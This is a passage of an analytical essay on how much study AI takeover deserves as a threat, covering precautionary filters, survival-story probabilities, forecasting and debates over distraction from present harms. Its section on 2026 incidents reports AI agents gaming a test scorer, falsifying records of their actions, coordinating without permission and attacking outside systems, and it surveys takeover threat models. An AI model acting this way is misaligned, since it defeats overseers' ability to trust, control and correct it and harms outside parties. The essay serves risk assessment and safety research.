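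These tests apply the many-gods objection to Pascal's wager by making people look for competing possibilities before acting on one. People can use them without assigning probabilities, but must still compare how plausible the possibilities are. The tests are better for identifying bad arguments than for ranking good ones. Hansson suggests that novelty, effects without limits in space or time, and interference with the balance of complex systems are further signs that a possibility is serious.

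The British philosopher Rupert Read puts most weight on ruin. In *How to think responsibly about the climate crisis, via precautionary reasoning*, he draws on the risk writer Nassim Taleb to argue that people should not gamble when the possible damage has no clear limit. His principle concerns harms that spread through a whole system. He points out in *What philosophy can tell us about dealing with uncertainty, systemic risk* that the worst that can happen to a pedestrian is one death, so the principle does not forbid crossing the road.

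Potential for ruin cannot be the only criterion for study, because the most absurd stories are often the most ruinous. Read therefore excludes "mad" threats, such as a Giant Pumpkin that takes revenge on the Earth. He accepts that no algorithm separates these from real threats, but argues, following Ludwig Wittgenstein, that a doubt needs grounds before anyone has to answer it. That is right about the Pumpkin but less helpful when sensible people disagree, and a confident judgment can be wrong, as Nordmann's was when he called human-level AI incredible. Read is also wary of study as a remedy. Where people could simply stop polluting, he considers the call for more science a dangerous way to delay action.

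In *Emerging Technologies, Extreme Uncertainty, and the Principle of Rational Precautionary Reasoning*, Beyleveld and Brownsword propose a principle under which regulators consider how bad each possible mistake would be. They illustrate it with the 2010 eruption of an Icelandic volcano. If regulators had known nothing about volcanic ash, they would have risked either grounding aircraft needlessly or letting some crash. Letting aircraft crash would have been the worse mistake, so grounding them would have been rational.

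The principle applies only in "extreme uncertainty", when the probability could be anywhere between 0 and 1. If research could reduce the uncertainty, Beyleveld and Brownsword recommend a moratorium rather than a permanent ban. They do not always require evidence, but they think bare logical possibility is not enough where a more demanding kind of possibility applies. This condition matters because someone who knew nothing about a technology would also not know whether giving it up might cause a catastrophe, and Manson's objection would apply again.

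### Grey goo, a collider disaster and an alien invasion

The filters give different results for three catastrophes that could each end humanity. In one, people send powerful radio messages to other stars, and hostile aliens follow the messages back to Earth.

| Filter | Grey goo | Collider disaster | Alien invasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-off at one in a million | No answer without a number | Excluded as calculated, barely included after the allowance for error | No answer without a number |
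| Known mechanism | Partly passes | Passed until physicists had checked it | Fails |
| Alternative effects and causes | Passes on causes, disputed on effects | Nearly fails on causes | Fails on both |
| Ruin | Passes if credible | Passes if credible | Passes only if credible |
| Rational precautionary reasoning | A moratorium at most | A ban if the doubt is total, otherwise not applicable | Radio silence if the doubt is total |

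Grey goo shows why the council cannot rely on a cut-off alone. Its mechanism has some support, since von Neumann showed that machines could in principle copy themselves, and bacteria do so every day. But nobody has shown that a machine could feed on almost anything and outcompete living things. Grey goo passes Hansson's test on causes because the danger is specific to self-copying machines. On effects, however, somebody might argue that assemblers could equally well save humanity from a plague. Neither side can show that its story is more plausible, which weakens the case for a ban but not for a feasibility study, which would help both sides.

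The sharpest disagreement is over the collider. The natural collisions that Hansson cited against Roache suggest that the disaster is no more plausible with a collider than without one. This is not quite decisive, because cosmic rays would produce fast-moving remnants, while a collider could produce slow ones that might stay in the Earth. Beyleveld and Brownsword say the answer depends on how much people know. If the doubt were total, regulators should give up the physics to save the world. If the evidence shows that a disaster is very unlikely, the principle does not apply and regulators should use ordinary risk analysis. Regulators could learn which case applied only by having physicists study the question.

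Nautilus' *Outsmarting the CERNageddon* describes how physicists broke a black hole disaster scenario into specific questions that experts could test. They asked whether tiny black holes could form, whether they could last longer than a millisecond, and whether they could then swallow everything nearby.

There is no evidence that aliens exist, that they could reach Earth or that they would be hostile. They might also come even if we sent no messages, or come to help. Rendall imagines benevolent aliens who save humanity from its own emissions, and nobody can say whether they are less likely than hostile ones. Yet people who regarded the doubt as total might still have a reason to stay silent under Beyleveld and Brownsword's principle, because they would give up little by not sending messages. The same reasoning would apply to any small sacrifice that somebody could connect to an imagined disaster,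 which is a reason to be careful about calling a doubt total.

### Matching the effort to the support

Much of this disagreement arises because people use the filters to get a yes or a no. A government usually has to permit an activity or restrict it, but a research council can spend a day, a month or ten years studying a possibility. It does not need to decide exactly when a threat becomes credible, because it can give poorly supported threats a little time and increase that time as the support grows.

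Beyleveld and Brownsword cite a classification of risks from work by Wolfgang van den Daele and colleagues on genetically modified crops. A speculative risk is supported by neither a credible hypothesis nor experience. A hypothetical risk follows from accepted theory, but nobody has the data to give it a probability. A probabilistic risk is supported by both theory and evidence. For a speculative risk, a specialist could spend a day looking for a mechanism. A hypothetical risk would justify a fuller investigation of the weakest step, such as whether anyone could build an assembler. A probabilistic risk could justify a long research programme if important questions remained open.

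One objection is that this is circular, because a threat may lack support only because nobody has studied it, and a council that funds only well-supported threats would never find out. The day's work on speculative risks is meant to address this. It takes so little time that the council can be generous about what it examines and include some ideas that most experts consider foolish.

If two threats are equally well supported, the council should favor the one that would do more harm and the one that people could do something about. But the size of the harm should not make up for a complete lack of support, or the council would have to give in to the mugger again. When a study removes the support for a threat, the council should put less effort into studying it. Once several independent arguments had made a collider disaster very implausible, another team repeating the same calculation would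 have added little, though a team looking for a new kind of error might still have been worthwhile.

This would be practical even with a very long list. Suppose the council lists a thousand possible catastrophes. A single researcher would need about four and a half working years to spend a day on each. If 50 of them then deserved a month each, that would take another four and a half years, and a full year on each of the five best-supported would bring the total to about 14 years. Spending a year on every item on the list would take a thousand years.

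The council would also have to reopen a case when new evidence appeared. If astronomers detected an artificial signal from another star, the possibility of an alien invasion would deserve more than a day's study, even though an invasion would be no more terrible than before.

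## How credible AI takeover is as a threat

How much effort a research council should put into studying AI takeover depends on the evidence for the threat. If takeover is a mere possibility, like an invasion by hostile aliens, a day's work is enough. If it is a credible threat of unknown probability, it deserves much more, perhaps a ten-year programme. If researchers can estimate its probability, as astronomers can for asteroid strikes, the council could use ordinary cost–benefit analysis and would hardly need a precautionary principle.

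Many people who study AI takeover do not consider it unlikely, though it often appears on lists of low-probability catastrophes. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne think the chance that AI will destroy humanity is significant, "say at least 5%". In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, the law professor Matthew Tokson (2024) cites a survey in which most AI experts put the chance of extinction or something equivalent at 10 per cent or more. How credible the threat is depends on whether these estimates are well founded.

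### Two premises and four survival stories

Cappelen and colleagues start from a short argument:

1. AI systems will become extremely powerful.
2. If AI systems become extremely powerful, they will destroy humanity.

Anyone who expects humanity to survive has to reject one of these premises. The paper describes four ways of doing so, which it calls survival stories. In a technical plateau, the science is too hard and nobody builds such systems. In a cultural plateau, humanity bans the research. In the alignment story, people build the systems, but destroying humanity would not serve the systems' goals. In the oversight story, some systems do aim to destroy humanity, but people reliably detect them and switch them off.

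"Destroy" here covers extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, and a loss of the ability to make meaningful choices. It excludes a world in which AI systems govern but allow people much freedom in their private lives, though that would still be a takeover if people wanted control back. It includes terrorists using AI to destroy humanity, which would not be a takeover. An estimate of the chance that AI destroys humanity is therefore only a rough guide to the chance of an AI takeover.

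The paper raises difficulties for each story. Someone who expects a technical plateau might argue that intelligence is not a single quantity that can keep increasing. Cappelen and colleagues answer that the danger does not require superintelligence, since millions of AI systems with roughly human abilities might be enough if people put them in charge of much of the economy and many weapons. Others doubt that larger language models will ever learn to plan, or expect developers to run out of human writing to train them on. Such obstacles might delay powerful AI for decades, but the paper covers the next few thousand years.

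AI systems may also speed up the research that produces their successors. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, considered this possibility at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July 2026 models was low, but thought they might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. This makes it harder to assume that AI progress will plateau.

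A cultural plateau requires governments to agree that AI is dangerous, give up its benefits and trust one another to do the same. Each developer would get most of the gains from continuing, while everyone would share the risk. Cappelen and colleagues think an accident might persuade governments to act, as the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 turned Americans against new nuclear power stations. But not all accidents have this effect, since cars kill more than a million people a year and governments haven't banned them.

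For the alignment story to hold, AI systems would only need to be indifferent to people, not good. A system that cared only about obscure mathematics might leave people alone. However, it would still need electricity and computers, which people also want, and it might resist their attempts to control it. If it did ignore humanity, companies would build something more useful. The paper also criticises the usual training method, in which people rate a model's answers and developers adjust the model towards the higher-rated ones.

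Oversight has to keep working, but human supervisors and off switches sometimes fail, and a small risk accumulates. A yearly chance of failure of 1 in 1,000 becomes about 3 per cent over thirty years and 63 per cent over a thousand. Cappelen and colleagues accept that better AI could also improve safety, but they expect safety to fall behind at times, and over thousands of years there would be many such times.

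### Multiplying the chances of failure

AI destroys humanity, on this account, only if all four stories fail. Suppose that each has an even chance of failing, given that the ones before it have failed. The chance of destruction is then

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0625

or 6.25 per cent. The paper gives several other sets of figures, four of which appear here with the chance of success for each story.

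| | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Chance of destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Someone with most faith in alignment | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The pessimist's and the strong optimist's estimates for each story differ only by a factor of nine, but multiplying the estimates together makes the pessimist's final figure 6,561 times the strong optimist's. The method therefore cannot produce a figure that both sides would accept.

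Considering the four survival stories separately can show how much confidence a low estimate of the risk requires. Someone who gives the two plateaus a combined 80 per cent chance leaves a 20 per cent chance of extremely powerful AI. To keep the chance of destruction below 5 per cent, they must be more than 75 per cent sure that alignment or oversight would then succeed. To get it below one in a million, a person who trusted all four stories equally would have to be about 97 per cent sure of each.

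The calculation does not require the stories to be independent, as long as each chance is estimated on the assumption that the earlier stories have failed. For example, if the world has failed to ban dangerous research, companies and governments are probably racing each other, and they may take less care over alignment and oversight as a result. If that raised the last two chances of failure from 50 per cent to 70 and 80, the result would be 14 per cent instead of 6.25.

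The result also depends on how many stories are counted. Cappelen and colleagues treat some odd cases, such as rescue by aliens or a lasting stalemate between hostile AI systems, as special kinds of oversight. Counting one of these as a fifth story with an even chance of success would have halved the total to about 3 per cent. Sunstein made a similar objection to treating unknown possibilities as equally likely.

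More seriously, the same calculation works for almost any catastrophe. Humanity would survive grey goo if assemblers were impossible, if governments banned them, if their designers made them unable to spread, or if engineers could destroy them after they spread. If each of these four stories had an even chance of being true, the chance of catastrophe would again be 6.25 per cent. Cappelen and colleagues want to put the burden of proof on people who expect survival, by showing that their stories are speculative too. But nobody should accept a 6.25 per cent chance of grey goo merely because someone can list four ways to avoid it. Chemists' doubts about assemblers made it much more likely than not that they were impossible. The estimate for AI is likewise only as reliable as the evidence about each survival story.

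### Whether the forecasts mean anything

In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which AI experts and "superforecasters" (people with unusually good records of predicting political and economic events) spent months estimating existential risks and trying to persuade one another. The median AI expert gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 per cent.

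Estimates varied widely around those medians. A quarter of the AI experts gave 12 per cent or more and a quarter gave 0.25 per cent or less. Three quarters of the superforecasters gave 1 per cent or less. The organisers offered money for persuading others, but few people changed their minds. The figures are now mainly of historical interest, since they predate nearly all the evidence about how AI agents behave. They also cover only extinction, so a takeover that left people alive would not count.

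The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that estimates of the probability of human extinction caused by AI are guesses. They say a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic with past cases, a theory or a record of good forecasts, and that none of these is available for this risk.

Past cases help us estimate how likely an event is when they resemble it. An insurer can estimate a driver's chance of an accident from the records of similar drivers, a group statisticians call a reference class. For AI, people have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with many deaths as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these shows how likely people are to build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

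A good theory can make up for a lack of recorded cases. Nobody has recorded an asteroid strike large enough to end civilisation, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics well enough to work out how often large ones should occur. Progress in AI depends on inventions and on governments, and no comparable theory describes these. Some researchers estimate how much computing power human-level AI would need by comparing it with the brain. Narayanan and Kapoor find the assumptions shaky, and even a correct estimate would not show whether people could control such an AI.

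The remaining evidence is the forecaster's record. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters, F and G, who predict two different sets of events, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 100 per cent. F always gives the true probability. G does too, except that G never goes below 1 per cent, even for an event with a one-in-a-million chance. F is plainly better, but a judge would need about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another, to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing F score better. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that nobody could detect a forecaster who systematically exaggerates tiny risks.

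This conclusion is too strong. The numbers are large mostly because F and G answer different questions, so luck in which questions each one gets can hide the small difference in skill. If both answered the same questions, about a hundred thousand would be enough. Almost all the useful information would come from the thousand or so events whose true chance was below 1 per cent, and a judge could choose such questions deliberately. For example, if each of 300 unrelated events really had the 1 per cent chance a forecaster gave it, there would be only about a 5 per cent chance that none of them happened.

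So a judge could catch G with a suitable set of rare events, but could not establish that skill with rare events in general carries over to extinction. In a good example from Narayanan and Kapoor, nobody would start preparing for aliens because a forecaster with an excellent record on elections announced, without evidence, that they would land within a year.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who believe AI can change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about catastrophe are more likely to take up forecasting it. Some scoring rules impose an unlimited penalty for assigning zero probability to something that then happens, so an unsure forecaster does better to report the top of their range. People who don't reply to surveys may also differ from those who do, a criticism made of one well-known survey of AI researchers.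 Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments using forecasts to justify limiting people's freedom, not to forecasting as an academic exercise.

Tokson replies that the steps leading to extinction by AI have precedents. AI systems already exceed human ability in chess and many narrower tasks, which is evidence about whether they will do so in general. They have also pursued goals their designers did not intend. One system, trained to sort data quickly, learned to delete the data because that was quickest. And humans have driven many less capable species extinct, raising the rate of extinction to between 100 and 1,000 times its earlier level. Someone estimating the risk could assign a probability to each step and multiply them.

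These precedents make each step easier to believe, and the story of the hostile aliens has nothing comparable. They help much less with estimating a probability. To estimate the last step from invasive species, one would have to decide whether to count every species people have carried to a new place or only those that did serious damage, and the two fractions would be very different. The same problem of choosing a reference class arises at every step. Tokson is therefore persuasive that the threat is credible, but Narayanan and Kapoor are also persuasive that nobody can reliably estimate its probability.

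### What the forecasters got wrong

Since 2022, it has become possible to test how well people predict AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared eighteen months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, while the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

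The errors were sometimes large. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in yearly revenue by the end of 2026, and they passed $100 billion in July. Todd had predicted a score of 32 per cent by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and AI systems reached 94 per cent by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than a thousand AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI system's solution to one of these problems in September 2026, and by October AI systems had solved hundreds of other open problems.

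Todd's comparison gives some support to the view that the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent was also far too low, because anyone who expects AI to remain weak will naturally think it harmless. But a forecast of extinction combines the chance that powerful AI arrives with the chance that it then causes extinction, and Todd's evidence bears only on the first. Suppose a superforecaster in 2022 put the first at 20 per cent by 2100 and the second at 2 per cent, for a total of 0.4 per cent. If the forecaster then became certain that powerful AI was coming, the total would rise to 2 per cent. Most of the dispute about takeover is over how likely powerful AI would be to cause extinction if it arrived.

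Todd also notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now, although this covers only a short period and they were wrong about what AI would be able to do. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, similarly finds that people known for predicting AI well made technical forecasts that held up much better than their political and cultural ones. Politics will increasingly determine what happens, and whether governments could keep or regain control of AI is largely the kind of question these people have been bad at answering.

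Some people who expected catastrophe soon overestimated the speed of progress, though by less than many of their critics would have guessed. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own scenario, in which AI systems become superintelligent during 2027. Measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the speed they described, or about 75 per cent according to figures from July 2026.

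AI systems now predict ordinary events at least as well as the best people, so they might help estimate this risk. But Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, points out that researchers still have to learn how much this success declines on less ordinary questions, such as what would follow if some other event occurred. Whether humanity would go extinct if powerful AI were developed is a question of that kind, and no one could score the forecast if extinction occurred.

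### What AI systems have done

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February 2026 by a large international group of experts, reports that experts disagree widely about the risk of loss of control. It judged that existing systems still lacked the abilities to cause it, but were improving at relevant ones such as working without supervision. Events that summer added a good deal of evidence.

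In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could attack software. The agents were supposed to work in isolation. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models.

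Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test, and they set out to make the automated scorer pass them anyway. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Some agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined in regardless. Others risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. The agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their actions, and METR found small falsifications in about 7 per cent of the records it evaluated.

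METR's investigators had six days at OpenAI and far more material than they could read, so they relied heavily on AI systems that often made mistakes. The investigators lacked data on some of the agents' activity and did not examine a later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. The broad account is well supported because it rests on the agents' own messages and reasoning, but it may understate how far the behaviour went.

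Anthropic's models have also acted outside their instructions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns a security test by the British government's AI Security Institute. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, and Anthropic had switched off its usual safeguards against hacking.

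Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other cases, in which testers had told models they were in a simulation, but a set-up mistake had connected them to the internet and they entered real computer systems. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no further case as serious. The search suggests that such behaviour is rare across everything the models do, though the British test suggests it can be common in particular conditions. Neither rate is an estimate of the chance of takeover, because breaking into a computer while trying to pass a test falls far short of governing people.

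The following table compares these events with the steps a takeover would probably involve.

| Step | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI systems act against the wishes of the people in charge of them | Seen in several tests, with effects outside the tests |
| Many systems cooperate without permission | Seen on a large scale at OpenAI |
| They conceal what they are doing | Partly seen; the agents falsified records in order to deceive a scorer |
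| They keep operating after people try to stop them | Not established by METR, whose investigation covered events up to 13 July |
| They gain lasting control over humanity's future | No evidence |

Activity on the agents' main message board fell sharply once many of their runs had ended. The agents depended on computers that OpenAI controlled, and as far as METR could tell, they were pursuing a passing score rather than power. This is reassuring about these agents but less so about the argument for takeover. Cappelen and colleagues expect systems to seek resources and resist control because doing so helps with almost any goal. These agents organised, attacked an outsider and tampered with evidence for the sake of a trivial goal.

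Companies have begun to assess how dangerous their current models are. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) described a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that the company's models would act on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, divides the question into separate claims, including that the models are unlikely to be good at acting covertly and that severe, undetected misalignment is very unlikely. The company admits that the models may be better at concealment than it believes and may recognise tests more often than it thinks.

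In October 2026 METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, in which Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophe from the models was low. They agreed mainly because the models were not capable enough, rather than because Anthropic's training or safeguards had made them safe. They thought the report fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence, and they were not sure its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. The review was brief and relied on Anthropic's own document. Anthropic could have vetoed it, but asked only for minor changes, which did not alter the conclusions.

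In terms of the survival stories, METR was relying on a technical limit that models had not yet passed, and had much less confidence in alignment or oversight. Such a limit protects only while it lasts, so a low risk from the models of July 2026 does not rule out a high risk from their successors. Anyone who quotes the assessment as evidence that takeover is improbable has misread it.

### Turning scenarios into estimates people can criticise

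Analysts still have to combine the evidence about separate steps. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) propose a method that borrows from insurance. They think the main obstacle to assessing advanced AI is ignorance rather than Knightian uncertainty, since analysts cannot assign probabilities to disasters nobody has thought of. Analysts also tend to assume that nothing will be worse than the worst disaster so far.

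Their model is a request that the United States government makes of insurers. One year it asked them to suppose that terrorists had set off a radioactive car bomb in Atlanta on a Tuesday morning, and it specified the street corner, the date and the wind. No such attack has happened, but the description was exact enough for each insurer to work out which of its customers would be affected and roughly how much it would have to pay.

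For AI, an agency would write a similar story, setting out who does what at each stage and where a different decision would have prevented the disaster. A separate group of underwriters would estimate how likely the event is over a given period and how much damage it would do, and would revise their estimates in response to real events. The agency would combine the estimates, publish them with the story, and then write a new one, so that each round would describe some disasters no one had imagined before.

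An estimate based on a specific scenario lets critics dispute particular stages, unlike a bare statement that the chance of doom is 10 per cent. Suppose AI agents inside a company set up copies of themselves without permission and disrupt a payment network for a week. If underwriters put the chance of this at 0.2 per cent a year and the damage at $50 billion, the expected loss is $100 million a year. Somebody who thinks this is too high can point to the stage they find implausible, perhaps because the network has a backup.

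Carpenter and colleagues want the writers and the underwriters to work independently. People who invent a story are likely to find it convincing, and people who expect to have to price it may invent only what they know how to price. Detail also restrains exaggeration, because every extra condition makes a story less probable. But readers may find a vivid story more likely than a vague one, so the underwriters need to remember that they are pricing one path among many. Adding up the described paths will leave out those that nobody has described.

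The method has not yet produced an estimate for takeover, and it would be least reliable there. Underwriters have no record of takeover losses to check their estimates against. The mathematical model also assumes that the average loss from a catastrophe is finite, which may not hold if losses have the fat tails Weitzman described. Insurers can also price a week-long payments outage far more sensibly than the permanent loss of self-government.

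Forecasting would work better for intermediate events that could lead to a takeover. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers the risk of one such event, "rogue deployments" at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, in which AI agents run inside a company without its permission. People can define such an event, look for it and find out afterwards whether their forecasts were right. Estimates for several intermediate events would show which stages of a takeover deserve the most doubt, but they would not give a probability of takeover itself.

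### Which filters AI takeover passes

A fixed cut-off gives only a hint of whether AI takeover is a credible threat, because no estimate of its chance can be defended against people who reject the assumptions behind it. Someone who relied equally on the four survival stories would have to be about 97 per cent sure of each to put the danger below one in a million, and METR's doubts about Anthropic's methods make it hard to be that sure about alignment or oversight. This shows only that a very low estimate would need better support than it has, and the same is true of a high one.

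AI takeover meets the requirement of a known mechanism much better than assemblers did in 1986, when nobody had built anything close to one. AI systems exist, companies are paying to make them more capable, and researchers have watched them coordinate, deceive and attack without permission. The mechanism is incomplete, because nobody has shown how systems that evade control inside one company would keep power against governments, rival companies and everyone who could cut off their electricity. But several parts of it have been observed, unlike any part of a mechanism for alien invasion.

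AI takeover has mixed results on Hansson's tests. It passes the test of alternative causes, since it could hardly happen without AI. It does less well on the test of alternative effects, because an optimist can argue that powerful AI might equally well save humanity from a pandemic or a war. That argument is a serious one against stopping AI development, but a weak one against research on takeover, which would help people get those benefits safely.

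A takeover would also be ruinous, because the loss of control is lasting by definition. As with the Giant Pumpkin, this severity matters only once there is some reason to believe in the threat. Beyleveld and Brownsword's principle probably no longer applies, because people now know too much about how AI systems behave to be in total doubt.

AI takeover is therefore a credible threat of unknown probability. In the classification that Beyleveld and Brownsword cite, it comes closest to a hypothetical risk. Parts of it are closer to a probabilistic risk, since researchers can already measure how often a model breaks the rules of a test. Nobody knows enough to call the threat as a whole either "low-probability" or probable. For a hypothetical risk, the council would put its effort into the weakest step. Here, that is the step from misconduct that a company can still stop by switching off its computers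 to control that nobody can take back.

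## What studying AI takeover costs

The case for early study depends on its downsides being small compared with the harm it might prevent. For AI takeover, spending on salaries and computers may be the smallest of those downsides. Critics think attention to takeover draws attention away from people AI is already harming and benefits the companies building the technology. Some philosophers argue that safety work can make an eventual disaster worse, and some AI researchers worry that models learn to misbehave from training on text about AI systems that do.

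### Whether takeover distracts people from present harms

Jecker, Atuire and colleagues (2024), in *AI and the falling sky*, argue that predictions of human extinction make good headlines, so people give them too much weight and overlook the harm AI is doing now. In a preliminary study, for example, the language model GPT-4 recommended different treatments depending on a patient's race or gender. An American court fined a lawyer $5,000 for a brief that cited precedents ChatGPT had invented. The paper's other examples include misinformation, threats to privacy and the replacement of human artists.

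Jecker and colleagues also think AI draws attention away from other dangers to humanity, such as nuclear weapons and drug-resistant infections. They consider it inconsistent to halt AI because of an existential risk while doing little about these. They still treat takeover as a serious concern, but want a "wide-angle lens" that includes other concerns too. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, similarly accept that long-term risks matter but think extreme hopes and fears both weaken AI governance.

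Like Nordmann, Jecker and colleagues treat concern as a scarce resource. They show that present harms are serious, but not that these harms would get more attention if people stopped discussing takeover. One of their own examples suggests otherwise. In 2023, when warnings of extinction were prominent in the news, the journal *Nature* polled 1,600 scientists about AI in research. Most worried about immediate problems, with 58 per cent saying AI tools could entrench bias and 55 per cent that they could make fraud easier.

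Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) formalise the complaint in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. In their version, talk of existential risk distracts people from the harm AI is already doing by increasing investment in AI, letting technology executives dominate the policy debate, helping companies steer discussion towards the future, and leading politicians to legislate for systems that do not exist yet.

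They find little evidence for this. They point out that California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content in 2024 but vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. President Biden's executive order on AI also covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that Britain's House of Lords said fears for human existence were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers. These politicians had heard the warnings and still gave priority to present harms. But the examples are few, and they predate the incidents of summer 2026, which may have changed what legislators worry about.

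Swoboda and colleagues also deny that attention is fixed, since worry about one danger from AI can lead people to notice others. They cite findings by Grunewald that interest in AI ethics, measured by Google searches, held steady or grew as concern about extinction rose. They concede that some trade-offs are real. For example, a government that sees bias as the main problem might pay for cleaner training data, which might do nothing to prevent a takeover. One co-author works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful models. This affiliation is a reason to check the paper's examples, but not to dismiss them.

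In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price objects to a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" and a *Washington Post* article that called the danger "a purely hypothetical risk". Price argues that wrongly dismissing a catastrophe is far worse than wrongly investigating one, so those who want to dismiss the danger bear the heavier burden of proof. He thinks *Nature*'s editors could not have had the expertise to meet it.

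His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 and killed its crew of seven. Engineers at the company that supplied the rubber seals in its rockets had warned that the seals might fail in the cold. Managers overruled them under pressure from NASA. NASA's management had aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while its engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100.

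The engineers had specific evidence about the seals, so their case supports listening to warnings backed by evidence. It does not help a newspaper decide how much coverage to give each danger. An editor could agree with Price that researchers should investigate takeover and still think the public hears too much about it. Price accepts that time and money are limited, but he thinks this is a reason to study near and distant risks together, partly because decisions about present systems limit what people can do later.

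Some work addresses both present harms and takeover. An article in TIME recommends independent audits of AI companies. Auditors have already uncovered bias in facial recognition, and they might also catch systems that try to escape human control. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* suggests that focusing on present concerns could also reduce the longer-term danger. If so, separate research on takeover might be unnecessary. Swoboda and colleagues discuss a similar argument, that AI catastrophes depend on familiar human failings such as recklessness, so governments could prevent them by tackling those failings. They reply that somebody has to study the catastrophes to find out which failings matter. For instance, a regulator who has never considered that AI agents might falsify records is unlikely to ask an auditor to check for it.

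### What survey experiments can show

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether such narratives distract the public. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people in total: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third.

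Some participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in style would not affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how great their impact would be.

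The existential headlines made people more worried about existential risks. They raised ratings of AI's capability to cause such risks by 0.28 in the first study and 0.25 in the third, on a scale from 1 to 5. The table shows the same headlines' effect on ratings of immediate risks, compared with the control group. The *p*-value is the probability of a change at least this large if the headlines had no effect, adjusted for the number of hypotheses tested.

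| Rating of immediate risks | Study | Change | Adjusted *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, 1 to 5 | 1 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability, 1 to 5 | 3 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability, 1 to 10 | 3 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood, 1 to 10 | 2 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood, 1 to 10 | 3 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact, 1 to 10 | 2 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact, 1 to 10 | 3 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Only the 0.42 drop in perceived impact suggests distraction. The drop narrowly missed statistical significance at the usual 0.05 level, and the larger third study did not reproduce it. Participants thought AI was more able and more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

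The experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make people stop caring about bias or misinformation. But participants could raise one rating without lowering another, while a foundation with one grant to award or a committee with one afternoon for a hearing has to choose. The experiments also measured people's views after a single reading, and the critics are worried about years of coverage.

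Nobody appears to have measured directly whether money and experts move from work on present harms to work on takeover. Grunewald found that organisations working on AI ethics continued to receive funding, so their funding did not collapse, but it may have grown more slowly than it would have otherwise. Showing displacement would require knowing how the money would otherwise have been spent and what the experts would have worked on. Elon Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million for research on existential risk from AI, and it is far from obvious that he would otherwise have spent it on algorithmic bias.

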